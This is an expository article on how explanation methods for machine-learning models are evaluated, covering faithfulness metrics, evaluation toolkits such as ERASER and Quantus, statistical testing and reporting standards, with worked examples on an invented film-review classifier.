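# Standardising and statistically testing evaluations of explanation methods for machine learning

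## Explanation methods and the scores used to judge them

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually one input, and describes what the model relied on to produce its output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) developed these methods because many of the most successful models, especially deep neural networks, have too many parameters for anyone to see directly why they made a prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer tracing an error to a spurious feature, and creditors in the United States, who must by law give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. An explanation that misdescribes the model can lead the clinician to trust the wrong evidence or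 the developer to fix the wrong problem.

A second line of research therefore tries to measure how good explanations are. It has produced several dozen metrics (formulas that give an explanation a quality score) and software packages that compute them. But two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) warn in *Quantus* that even a single metric's results can be highly sensitive to the settings a user chooses.

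### Feature attribution

Evaluation research has concentrated on feature attribution, the kind of explanation that gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number for its importance to one output. Take a classifier that reads film reviews and returns the probability that a review is positive. For "The plot drags but the acting is superb" it returns 0.90. An attribution for that prediction might look like this (the classifier and all its numbers are invented):

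| The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.22 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

According to these scores, "superb" raised the prediction most and "drags" lowered it most. A rationale is a subset of the words selected as important, without their scores. Here it could be the two highest-scoring words, "acting" and "superb".

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value, which gives the effect of a very small change in that value. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates gradients along the straight line from a reference input, such as a black image or an all-zero word embedding, to the actual input, and scales them by the distance between the two. The attributions then sum to the difference between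 the model's outputs at the two ends, a property called completeness. (The numbers above sum to 0.40, so they have this property if the classifier returns 0.50 for an empty review.) Grad-CAM applies to convolutional image networks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it weights each activation map of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds up the maps and keeps the positive part, which yields a coarse heatmap over the image.

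LIME and the general form of SHAP do not need access to the model's internals. LIME runs the model on many perturbed copies of the input, fits a linear model to the results, and uses its coefficients as attributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which treats features as players and assigns each one its average contribution over all the groups of other features it could join. Calculating these contributions requires replacement values for the features absent from a group. One can draw these values from reference data, either ignoring the features that remain or conditioning on them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two choices agree only when the features are independent.

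Finally, many language models include attention, a component that uses learned weights to mix the network's representations of the words. Researchers often use these weights as explanations, taking a high weight as a sign that a word is important. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, are cautious about this interpretation because each representation already contains information from neighbouring words when the model applies the weights.

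### Why there is no answer key

These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. In that comparison, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

When two classifiers disagree, their predictions can be checked against the labels of a test set. Attributions normally have no such labels, and more annotators would not be enough to solve this. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as underdetermined, because there are as many unknowns as features and only one prediction to constrain them. In the film review, eight numbers must account for one probability. Completeness fixes their sum but leaves seven of them free. Further conditions can narrow the choice, but people disagree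 about which to impose, since the field has no accepted definition of a correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, and that the choice between them depends on which set of axioms one prefers. Correct attributions are known mainly for artificial tasks, which researchers build so that they know in advance which features the model must use.

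*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) sorts attempts to get round this problem into three groups. Researchers can ask people whether an explanation makes sense or helps them. They can prove that a method satisfies certain axioms, though several methods may satisfy the same axioms and still return different explanations. Or they can perturb the input and measure whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies it should. Most current faithfulness metrics belong to this last group and are necessarily indirect.

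### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures plausibility and cannot be used to measure faithfulness, since anyone who could tell that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' performance does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the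 highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

Comparing heatmaps with regions that people have drawn can also penalise faithful explanations. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful heatmap will mark the road, but it will score lower against a box drawn round the car than an unfaithful heatmap that marks only the car.

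Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. They ask for degrees of faithfulness instead, which a numerical metric can at least express.

### Scoring an explanation by removing features

Let f(x) be the model's score for the class it predicts on input x, and let xₖ be the same input after the removal of the k features with the highest attributions, so that x₀ is x itself. A plot of f(xₖ) against k is a deletion curve. If the top-ranked features mattered to the model the curve falls steeply and the area under it is small. Gevaert and colleagues write that area as an average over the L removal steps:

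Deletion = (1/L) × Σ f(xₖ), summed over k = 1, …, L

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had earlier defined the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drops in the score, and then averages again over all images in the dataset:

AOPC = (1/(L+1)) × Σ [f(x) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, …, L

Suppose that removing "superb" from the film review lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.45, then removing "acting" lowers it to 0.25, and then removing "but" lowers it to 0.20. The deletion score is (0.45 + 0.25 + 0.20)/3 = 0.30, where lower is better, and the AOPC is (0 + 0.45 + 0.65 + 0.70)/4 = 0.45, where higher is better. For the same L removals and the same f, AOPC equals L/(L+1) times f(x) minus the deletion score, with the subtraction done first, so the two scores carry the same information.

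Insertion runs the other way. It starts from an input with nothing in it and adds features back, the most important first:

Insertion = (1/L) × Σ f(input holding only the top k features), summed over k = 1, …, L

A good explanation makes the insertion curve rise early, so a larger area under it is better. Papers differ on what the empty starting image should be. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because a classifier may mistake an oval patch of a photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion they fill regions with a constant value, because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence*, a 2022 paper on another attribution method, starts insertion from a black image. It favours deletion because the early steps of deletion stay close to a real input, while insertion begins far from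 one. The underlying concern is out-of-distribution inputs, which are so unlike the training data that the output may change for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

For a rationale R, with no ranking inside it, DeYoung and colleagues use two differences:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the rationale lowered the model's confidence. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when *only* the rationale remains, so a low value is good despite the name. For R = {acting, superb}, the invented classifier gives 0.25 to the review without those words, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. If it gives 0.96 to "acting superb" alone, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06. The negative sign means that confidence rose without the rest of the sentence, as expected when the rest includes "drags".

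If the rationale is instead {but, superb}, and the classifier returns 0.15 without these two words and 0.84 on them alone, comprehensiveness rises to 0.75 and sufficiency rises to 0.06. This rationale is therefore better than the previous one by comprehensiveness but worse by sufficiency, where lower scores are better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can disagree in this way. Infidelity compares attributions with the output changes they predict under perturbation.

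When the explanation is an attribution, the evaluator must choose how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues either remove the average number that human annotators marked in that dataset, or remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and average the results, as the AOPC does. They applied the second rule to ERASER, a set of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. In the results for its film reviews, plausibility and faithfulness diverge. Plausibility, or agreement with the human marks, is measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

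| Source of word scores | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people but came last of the three real methods on comprehensiveness, while LIME did the reverse. On two of the other datasets, however, LIME led on both measures. On one of those, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, attention and random scores both had a sufficiency of 0.122, so a random baseline was needed to see that attention did no better than chance on that measure.

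Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heatmaps, and the erasure tests built on them, assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. This assumption fails for a phrase like "not bad", where the effect of one word depends on the other.

### Six families of metrics

Removal metrics make up much of one family among several. Hedström and colleagues, whose software toolkit Quantus collects more than thirty metrics, group them in six:

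- Faithfulness: whether the features that an explanation ranks higher affect the model's output more.
- Robustness: whether the explanation stays stable under slight changes to the input that leave the output about the same.
- Localisation: whether the highlighted evidence falls inside a region of interest, such as a box round the object.
- Complexity: whether the explanation is concise and uses few features.
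- Randomisation: whether the explanation deteriorates as one randomises the data labels or the model's parameters.
- Axiomatic: whether the explanation has certain formal properties, such as completeness.

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation for models that combine text, images and other data, also adopts this grouping for its objective metrics. But the families differ in how they relate to faithfulness. Localisation scores have the same problem as the car and road example. Robustness scores rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. They think this assumption is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to establishing it. Complexity scores do not establish faithfulness, because a short explanation can still be wrong.

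### From metric to verdict

An evaluation requires several choices besides the metric. The experiment by Samek and colleagues is a useful example because they reported their settings in detail. They compared gradient heatmaps, the deconvolution method (an older way of projecting activations back to pixels) and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network so that each layer preserves the total.

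| Step | Decision | Choice in Samek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Which formula scores the explanation | AOPC |
| Removal operator | How to take features out | Fill 9 × 9 pixel regions with uniform random values |
| Score per input | How far to go, and which output to follow | First 100 regions, 15.7% of the image; score of the predicted class; ten repetitions |
| Aggregation | How to combine scores | Mean over 5,040 images, separately for three datasets |
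| Control | What to compare with | Regions in random order |
| Test | How to tell a difference from chance | No named test |
| Verdict | What to conclude | Relevance propagation does best on all three datasets |

Changing an entry in any other row might have changed the last row. On the SUN397 dataset, the gradient heatmaps did worse than random order, while on MIT Places, with the same classifier, they were at first clearly better. A study that pooled the two datasets, or left out the random-order control, would have missed this failure. Samek and colleagues attributed it to the SUN397 images lying outside the classifier's training data.

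Shanklin and colleagues describe the upper part of this table more abstractly, as a choice of comparisons, a rule for assessing the model's response to each, and a rule for combining the assessments. They think that requiring faithfulness alone does not settle any of these, so whoever runs the evaluation should justify each choice by the setting in which people will use the explanation. That seems right, and it also applies to the control and the test, which the scheme does not cover.

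### The statistical terms

Suppose that on 100 reviews, a method's rationales score on average 0.04 higher in comprehensiveness than random rationales of the same length, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 across reviews.

The null hypothesis is the assumption of no effect, which here means that the method's rationales perform the same on average as random ones. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is just under 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

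A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true average difference 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. In the example, the interval runs from barely above zero to about 0.08. This is more informative than the p-value because it shows that the true advantage could be close to zero or twice as large as the observed one.

Effect size is the magnitude of the difference, either in the metric's own units (0.04) or divided by the standard deviation (0.2). Papers need to report it separately from the p-value because a large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. With the same standard deviation, an advantage of 0.004 on 10,000 reviews would give about the same p-value as an advantage of 0.04 on 100 reviews.

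The multiple-comparison problem arises when a study runs many tests. Six explanation methods make 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on four metrics takes 60 tests. If no method differed from any other, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce three false positives on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 95% if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction, the crudest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives roughly 0.0008. The count should include unreported tests. A researcher who tries five replacement values for the removed words and reports only the one under which the new method wins has still run five comparisons.

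## What evaluation toolkits fix and what they leave open

If the replacement value isn't fixed in advance, a researcher can try five values and publish only one result. Evaluation toolkits, the software packages and benchmarks that compute the metrics, remove part of this freedom. Some supply data and a scoring rule, while others supply a collection of formulas with default settings that a user may change or never notice.

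### What the user supplies

ERASER fixes the most. DeYoung and colleagues converted its seven datasets to one format of inputs, human rationales and outputs, and added annotations to many of them. Participants supply a model and its rationales or word scores, and the benchmark sets the metrics and the rule for how many words to remove. Leaving the choice of model open affects the scores. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's probability drops when the rationale is removed. A more confident model starts from a higher probability, so it can score higher without better rationales. DeYoung and colleagues thought that measuring faithfulness needed more research.

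Quantus, the toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, fixes the formulas for its metrics and leaves nearly everything else to the user, who supplies a trained model, a batch of labelled inputs, and a function that produces explanations. According to Quantus' *getting started example*, users can write this function themselves if it returns an array of the same shape as the input. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) counted 36 metrics in the July 2025 version of Quantus. The toolkit also gives access to 26 explanation methods, all from other libraries, but the paper lists no benchmark datasets for it.

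Older counts of the metrics in Quantus are lower. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) attributes 27 metrics to it: nine for faithfulness, six for localisation, four for robustness, three each for complexity and axioms, and two for randomisation.

Captum, Facebook's library for PyTorch models, mainly produces explanations. Pereira and colleagues report that it has one faithfulness metric and one robustness metric. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, report that it has none. The two papers may differ on whether two functions count as built-in evaluation.

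OpenXAI and M4 are benchmarks for feature attribution. In *xai_evals*, Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025) describe OpenXAI as flexible but doubt that its findings carry over to real settings, because it relies on generated data. M4 concentrates on faithfulness across several kinds of data and model, and they criticise it for leaving out robustness. The table of earlier work in *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) seems to include both benchmarks under their authors' names, with eleven metrics of faithfulness and stability for OpenXAI and six of faithfulness for M4. BEExAI, a 2024 benchmark, accepts attributions from any method. According to Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues, it measures fidelity (another word for faithfulness), robustness and complexity.

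Seth and colleagues' package, xai_evals, both generates and scores explanations. For tabular data, the user supplies a model, the name of an explanation method such as SHAP, the training and test data, and the type of task. One command then returns a row of eight scores. In their example, SHAP gets a comprehensiveness score of −0.0124 on a random forest that classifies irises. Taken at face value, this score means that removing the features SHAP ranked highest made the model very slightly more confident. The row contains no confidence interval and no score for a random explanation, so the user cannot tell whether −0.0124 differs from zero or from the score a random explanation would get.

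### The defaults behind one score

A single metric shows how many decisions a default can contain. Faithfulness Correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, takes random groups of features, all of the same size k. For each group it adds up the attributions, replaces the features, and records how far the output drops. The score is the correlation between the sums and the drops. With aᵢ for the attribution of feature i, the formula in DEEL's *MuFidelity* amounts to:

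Faithfulness Correlation = Corr( Σ aᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x with S replaced) ), taken over random groups S of size k

For the film review from the previous section, four groups of two words might give these values (the last two drops are invented, like the classifier):

| Words replaced | Sum of attributions | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|
| acting, superb | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| but, superb | 0.51 | 0.75 |
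| plot, drags | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| The, is | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The correlation is 0.97. If the user discards the signs of the attributions first, the sum for "plot" and "drags" becomes 0.26 and the correlation falls to 0.87, even though the explanation and the model are the same.

The reference page for the metric in Quantus sets k to 224, the number of groups to 100 and the replacement value to "black", and keeps the signs. These numbers suit images. A group of 224 pixels covers less than 0.5 per cent of a 224 × 224 photograph. It covers 22 per cent of a 32 × 32 image from CIFAR-10, a common test set, which makes the intervention much harsher. A bank's table with 14 columns has too few features for a group of this size.

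The score is noisier when it is computed over fewer groups. Even if an explanation had no relation to the model's behaviour, its correlation over 100 independent groups would fall between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95 per cent of cases. Averaging over many images reduces this noise. By default, Quantus returns only an aggregate over the inputs, so anyone who wants a confidence interval or a test on paired scores has to turn aggregation off to get the individual values.

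In Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis*, the software prints a warning that the score is likely to depend on the replacement value, the group size and the number of groups. In *Getting Started*, the developers add that normalising explanations or dropping their signs can significantly affect results, and they ask users to read each metric's documentation before applying it. A study that reports only "Faithfulness Correlation, computed with Quantus" therefore omits information that the developers consider necessary.

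Evaluators must also choose whether a metric uses a classifier's raw scores, called logits, or the probabilities usually computed from them. DEEL, the research project behind the Xplique toolkit, finds no consensus on which to use and observes that the choice changes which methods rank best.

Which of two methods scores better can depend on whether drops are measured in probabilities or logits. Suppose that removing method A's top words lowers one review from 0.99 to 0.95 and leaves a second unchanged, while removing method B's top words leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second from 0.60 to 0.50. In probabilities, B has the larger average drop (0.05 against 0.02). In logits, A does, because the fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is 1.65 and the fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is only 0.41. By default, Xplique uses whatever the model returns, so whoever built the model decides which scale is used.

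### Coverage

The table shows what three of these toolkits provide for each part of an evaluation. "Not in the paper" means that the toolkit's paper doesn't describe a feature, though the software may have it.

| Part of the evaluation | ERASER (paper, 2019) | Quantus (software and documentation, 2025 unless stated) | xai_evals (paper, February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Agreement with human marks, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | 36 | Eight for tables, six for images |
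| Data and models | Seven text datasets; user brings the model | User brings both | User brings both |
| Removal operator | Deletes the words | User may supply one; "black" is the default value for Faithfulness Correlation (undated page) | Zeros for sufficiency; no value given for comprehensiveness |
| Aggregation | For word scores, mean over five removal shares | One aggregate over inputs by default for Faithfulness Correlation (undated page) | One row of scores; rule for combining inputs not in the paper |
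| Control explanation | Random word scores, in the paper | Comparison with an inverted explanation, in the software | Not in the paper |
| Model-randomisation check | None among its metrics | In the software | Named in the paper, with a formula that randomises no weights |
| Significance test or interval | None among its metrics | No setting for either in Faithfulness Correlation (undated page) | Not in the paper |

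The control explanation in Quantus was added after the toolkit's 2022 paper. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) introduced a measure called QGE, which compares an explanation's score with the score of its inverse, which ranks the least important features first. Quantus now implements QGE for many of its metrics.

Toolkit updates can also make old results hard to reproduce. According to release notes reprinted in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, the developers rewrote five metrics, including Faithfulness Correlation, to process inputs in batches, and deleted the earlier versions. They checked the new code against the old over 30 random runs per sample, so large differences are unlikely, but a study should still give the version number.

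The label "Randomisation" in Quantus is easy to misread. *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists two metrics in this family. Model Parameter Randomisation replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and measures how much the explanation changes. Random Logit leaves the network unchanged and compares the explanation of the class in question with that of another class picked at random. Both test whether an explanation depends on something it should depend on.

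A randomisation test in statistics is different from the metrics in the "Randomisation" family, so a paper can use every one of those metrics without having tested any difference for significance. Given the scores of two methods on the same 100 reviews, the test randomly swaps the two scores within each review, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one.

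### One name, several procedures

Two studies that report a metric under the same name may not have computed the same thing, as the formulas that Seth and colleagues give for xai_evals show. Standard software should at least prevent this mismatch.

Their comprehensiveness for tabular data resembles ERASER's, but it adds the drop once for each of the k removed features and then divides by the total number of features n, which multiplies ERASER's value by k/n. For the film review, removing "acting" and "superb" gives 0.65 in ERASER and 0.65 × 2/8 = 0.16 here. If removing two words caused the same drop in a review twice as long, the value would be 0.08.

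For sufficiency, they give ERASER's subtraction formula, in which a low value means that the selected features reproduce the prediction, but they say that a *high* value means this. Someone who followed their description would choose the worse explanation.

The formula they give for Faithfulness Correlation averages the absolute changes in the output, weighted by the absolute attributions. It contains no correlation and can never be negative. Reversing the sign of every attribution, so that "superb" counts as harmful and "drags" as helpful, would change the correlation in the table above from 0.97 to −0.97 but leave the printed formula's score unchanged.

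Seth and colleagues also expand the abbreviation MPRT as "Mean Pixelwise Robustness" and define it as the average change in the model's output from perturbing each pixel in turn. The papers they cite for it are about the model parameter randomisation test, which changes the weights, not the pixels. Their formula does not contain the attributions, so every explanation method would get the same value on a given image.

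The software may be better than the paper's description of it. Seth and colleagues state that the package relies on Quantus for its image metrics, so users probably get the usual versions under those names. The tabular metrics are a more serious problem. The published formula for "Faithfulness" averages products of absolute values, so the result cannot be negative, yet the iris example reports −0.568. The code evidently uses a different formula, and readers cannot tell from the paper what it is.

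Variants also arise when everyone implements their own formula correctly. The OpenXAI project (not the benchmark of the same name) offers a metric called MuFidelity in its PnPXAI toolkit. The documentation describes it as a correlation between attributions and changes in the output, like DEEL's metric, but it adds random noise to the input before masking, builds its groups from a grid, and uses 150 perturbations by default. DFKI, the German research centre that maintains the online version of *Unifying VXAI*, places a set of such metrics in one group. Some zero one feature at a time, some manipulate groups of fixed size, and some add noise to everything. They compare the change in the output with the raw attributions, the attributions scaled by the size of the perturbation, or the sum of the attributions.

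Peter and colleagues measured the same problem in explanation methods. They searched GitHub for packages that explain or evaluate time series classifiers and narrowed 589 repositories to six. Where two packages offered the same method, they ran both on the same network, which they had trained to recognise right bundle branch block, a heart conduction disorder, in electrocardiograms.

When the settings matched, four of the five methods gave identical results in both packages, but integrated gradients did not. One package used Captum's implementation and the other used one from Zennit, another attribution library. With an all-zero reference input and 50 steps in both, the two rankings of time points had an average correlation of −0.14 over 443 recordings, and the correlation did not exceed 0.5 in any recording. Only the Zennit version highlighted the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists use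 to recognise the disorder.

Once the model, the output and the reference input are fixed, the two programs' results for integrated gradients should differ only by small numerical errors. A gap this wide means that at least one program departs from the method's definition, or that some setting differed without anyone noticing. Quantus borrows methods from both libraries, so its users should also report which one they used.

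The same experiment provides less information about metrics. The three packages with evaluation metrics contain 52 between them, but one of the three takes all of its metrics from Quantus. Only the area under the ROC curve, which compares an attribution with a known correct region, had two independent implementations, and their values agreed. Peter and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Le and colleagues (2023) that found substantial variation between implementations of the same metric, and they think their own result reflects the lack of overlap between packages. This is reasonable, because agreement on one textbook statistic is weak evidence about metrics that depend on replacement values and random sampling.

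### What the surveys found

Surveys of the field have tried to establish what a complete evaluation would include. Nauta and colleagues (2023) reviewed papers that evaluate explanations quantitatively and sorted the metrics by twelve properties, known as the Co-12:

- correctness, output-completeness, consistency and continuity
- contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness and composition
- confidence, context, coherence and controllability

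Correctness is their term for faithfulness, and consistency means that identical inputs receive identical explanations. Compactness corresponds to what Quantus calls complexity.

Le and colleagues then used this list to assess 17 toolkits with 86 metrics between them. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) report in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* that Quantus had the widest coverage of these toolkits, with 6 of the 12 properties.

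Partial coverage of the Co-12 properties is not necessarily a shortcoming in a toolkit, because for some of the twelve an automatic metric may be neither available nor desirable. Software alone cannot determine, for example, whether an explanation suits a particular clinician. When Schiller and colleagues adapted the Co-12 to explanations of a model's uncertainty, they implemented only four properties and left out the other eight because these depend on the application, require the involvement of users or raise conceptual difficulties. Coverage also shows only that a toolkit has some metric for a property, not that the metric works. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, a 2023 paper, addresses this second question by evaluating the metrics themselves.

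Dembinsky and colleagues collected automatic metrics for every type of explanation. From 362 relevant publications, they extracted more than 360 individual metrics, whereas earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 metrics. They merged those that worked in similar ways into 41 groups, which they sort by the type of explanation, by how much context the evaluation needs, and by seven desired qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Merging makes the literature easier to survey, but two metrics in the same group can still perturb the input in different ways, as in the group described above.

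One of the 41 groups is "statistical significance testing". In its online entry, DFKI calls this a common strategy for checking whether an explanation differs meaningfully from random or naive ones, and cites 15 studies. For explanations based on concepts, such as "striped", researchers usually test whether the chosen concept has higher relevance scores than randomly sampled ones. In a more elaborate 2021 test, Hemamou and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real explanations from random ones and took high accuracy as a sign that the real ones contained structure.

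The entry is broader than its title. The 15 include Samek and colleagues, who compared against random order, a valuable control but not a significance test, and named no test for that comparison. The entry also describes only tests of an explanation against random or naive alternatives. Most papers that propose a new method claim that it beats existing ones, which calls for a test between two methods on the same inputs.

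These tools help only if researchers use them. Dembinsky and colleagues complain that many studies still support their explanations with a few hand-picked examples, which people find persuasive but judge poorly. As of October 2026, Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues write that adoption of Quantus and BEExAI is uneven and that most applied studies show the output of a single attribution method and inspect it by eye.

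Their own work illustrates one reason. The standard libraries had only limited support for DeBERTa-v3, the language model they wanted to explain, so they implemented the explanation methods themselves and measured how much the top 20 words from five methods overlapped. This is better than looking at one heatmap, but it measures only agreement, and the methods can agree on the wrong words.

### A reporting checklist

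Another approach leaves the choices free and asks researchers to disclose them. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items for any study that uses additive attributions, meaning those that divide a prediction among the features. They illustrate the list with a short report on an image classifier explained by integrated gradients:

| Item | What to report | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and the output explained | ResNet-50 network; logit of the predicted class |
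| R2 | What counts as a feature | Pixels |
| R3 | Reference input | The image, heavily blurred |
| R4–R5 | How features are made absent; path or sampling | Single reference; straight line in 200 steps |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied | Completeness, symmetry and others |
| R7 | Approximation error, seeds, variance | Error below 1% against a run with 2,000 steps |
| R8 | Model- or data-randomisation check | Passes as the layers are randomised in turn |
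| R9 | One faithfulness and one stability metric | Insertion 0.74; maximum sensitivity 0.18 |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Flat gradients; unnatural images along the path |

A study that followed this list would be far easier to reproduce than most, and the list might have exposed the discrepancy in integrated gradients sooner. But the list specifies the attribution in much more detail than the evaluation. The insertion score of 0.74 is given without the starting image, the number of images or the score of a random ordering, so nobody can tell whether it is good.

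R7 calls for variance estimates only for attributions that depend on random sampling, not for how much the metric varies from one input to the next. R8 calls for the result of a check but doesn't specify what counts as passing. In Sarpong and Commey's other example, a credit-risk model passes because its attributions have a similarity below 0.1 to those from a randomised copy, and readers have to take that threshold on trust. No item requires a control explanation or a significance test.

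R9 of the checklist recommends Quantus as a reference implementation. This settles the formula, but researchers would still need to report the group size, the replacement value and the treatment of signs.

Sarpong and Commey offer the list to authors and reviewers as a proposal and say that no community has ratified it. Dembinsky and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the field has neither standardised evaluation protocols nor a consensus on metrics. Legislation creates pressure for explanations but provides neither. Peter and colleagues cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which they summarise as requiring human oversight so that users can interpret and effectively oversee a system's outputs. A high faithfulness score would not show that users can do this.

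### Fixed defaults or a choice for each use

Schiller and colleagues argue for standardisation in the newer field of uncertainty explanations, where every group has used its own tasks and metrics. As a result, nobody can compare the methods systematically, reproduce results easily or tell whether the field is making progress. Another concern, for which Seth and colleagues cite work by Wickstrøm and colleagues, is that evaluation metrics can be manipulated. A default setting that everyone uses removes one opportunity for this, even if the default is arbitrary.

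Pereira and colleagues, however, conclude from earlier reviews that the right metric depends on the type of data, the form of the explanation and its intended use. Researchers designed many existing metrics for images. Localisation scores, for example, need a region of interest, which a table row does not have. Pereira and colleagues had to reshape each row of 32 tabular datasets into an image, with its columns as pixels, to apply Selectivity, a removal metric that Quantus implements for images.

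They also left out model-randomisation checks, which they consider more useful for deep networks. Sarpong and Commey, however, ask every study to include a randomisation check of the model or the data, and apply the model version to a credit model built from decision trees. Any universal default would therefore conflict with one of these two positions.

Defaults can be wrong as well as unsuitable. Sarpong and Commey argue that an all-zero reference is almost always a poor choice for computing image attributions, and prefer a blurred or average image. A similar objection applies to filling in black, as Quantus does by default for Faithfulness Correlation, because a network can react to the black patch itself. If a whole field adopted that value, its results would be comparable but might all share the same error.

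The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different settings. Toolkits differ on whether a high sufficiency is good or bad, whether a "correlation" is a correlation, and whether comprehensiveness is divided by the number of features. These differences have nothing to do with the needs of a clinician or a bank and only cause confusion. The toolkits could end them by agreeing on definitions and testing their code against shared examples with known answers.

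The replacement value, the size of the removed groups and the output to follow determine what the metric measures. A lender who wants to know why an applicant fell below a threshold may need different settings from a radiologist looking for the part of a scan that mattered. A common default is still useful as a point of reference. A study can report results under both the default and the settings that suit its purpose, and explain why they differ. The choice did little harm if the ranking of methods is the same under both, but readers need to know if it changes. The Quantus documentation presents this kind of comparison on its front page, where the strategy for replacing pixels alters the ranking.

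## How the metric and the way of removing features change the ranking

Changing either the metric or the value that replaces removed features can change the ranking of explanation methods, even when the other stays fixed.

### Why metrics disagree about the same explanation

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on which features an explanation selects. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also depends on the size of the attributions. It uses them to predict how far the model's output will drop when someone perturbs the input, and penalises the error:

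Infidelity = average of (predicted drop − actual drop)², over a chosen set of perturbations

When a perturbation removes words, the predicted drop is the sum of their attributions. For the film review, the four pairs of words used earlier to illustrate Faithfulness Correlation give an infidelity of about 0.025, where lower is better. Most of this comes from "but" and "superb", whose attributions predict a drop of 0.51 when the actual drop is 0.75. Multiplying every attribution by ten would leave the correlation at 0.97 and would not change sufficiency or comprehensiveness, but it would raise infidelity to about 12.

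Shanklin and colleagues express eight such criteria in terms of the three components mentioned earlier, which form the last three columns of this table. Six of the eight have already come up:

| Metric | Inputs compared with the original | Assessment of each response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Perturbed copies from a chosen distribution | Squared error of the predicted drop | Mean |
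| Faithfulness Correlation | Copies with random groups of features replaced | Actual drop, paired with the sum of attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | One copy without the rationale | Size of the drop | None needed |
| AOPC | Copies without the top 0, 1, 2, … features | Size of the drop | Mean |
| Sufficiency | One copy with only the rationale | Size of the drop, where small is good | None needed |
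| Insertion | Copies with only the top 1, 2, … features | Height of the score | Mean |

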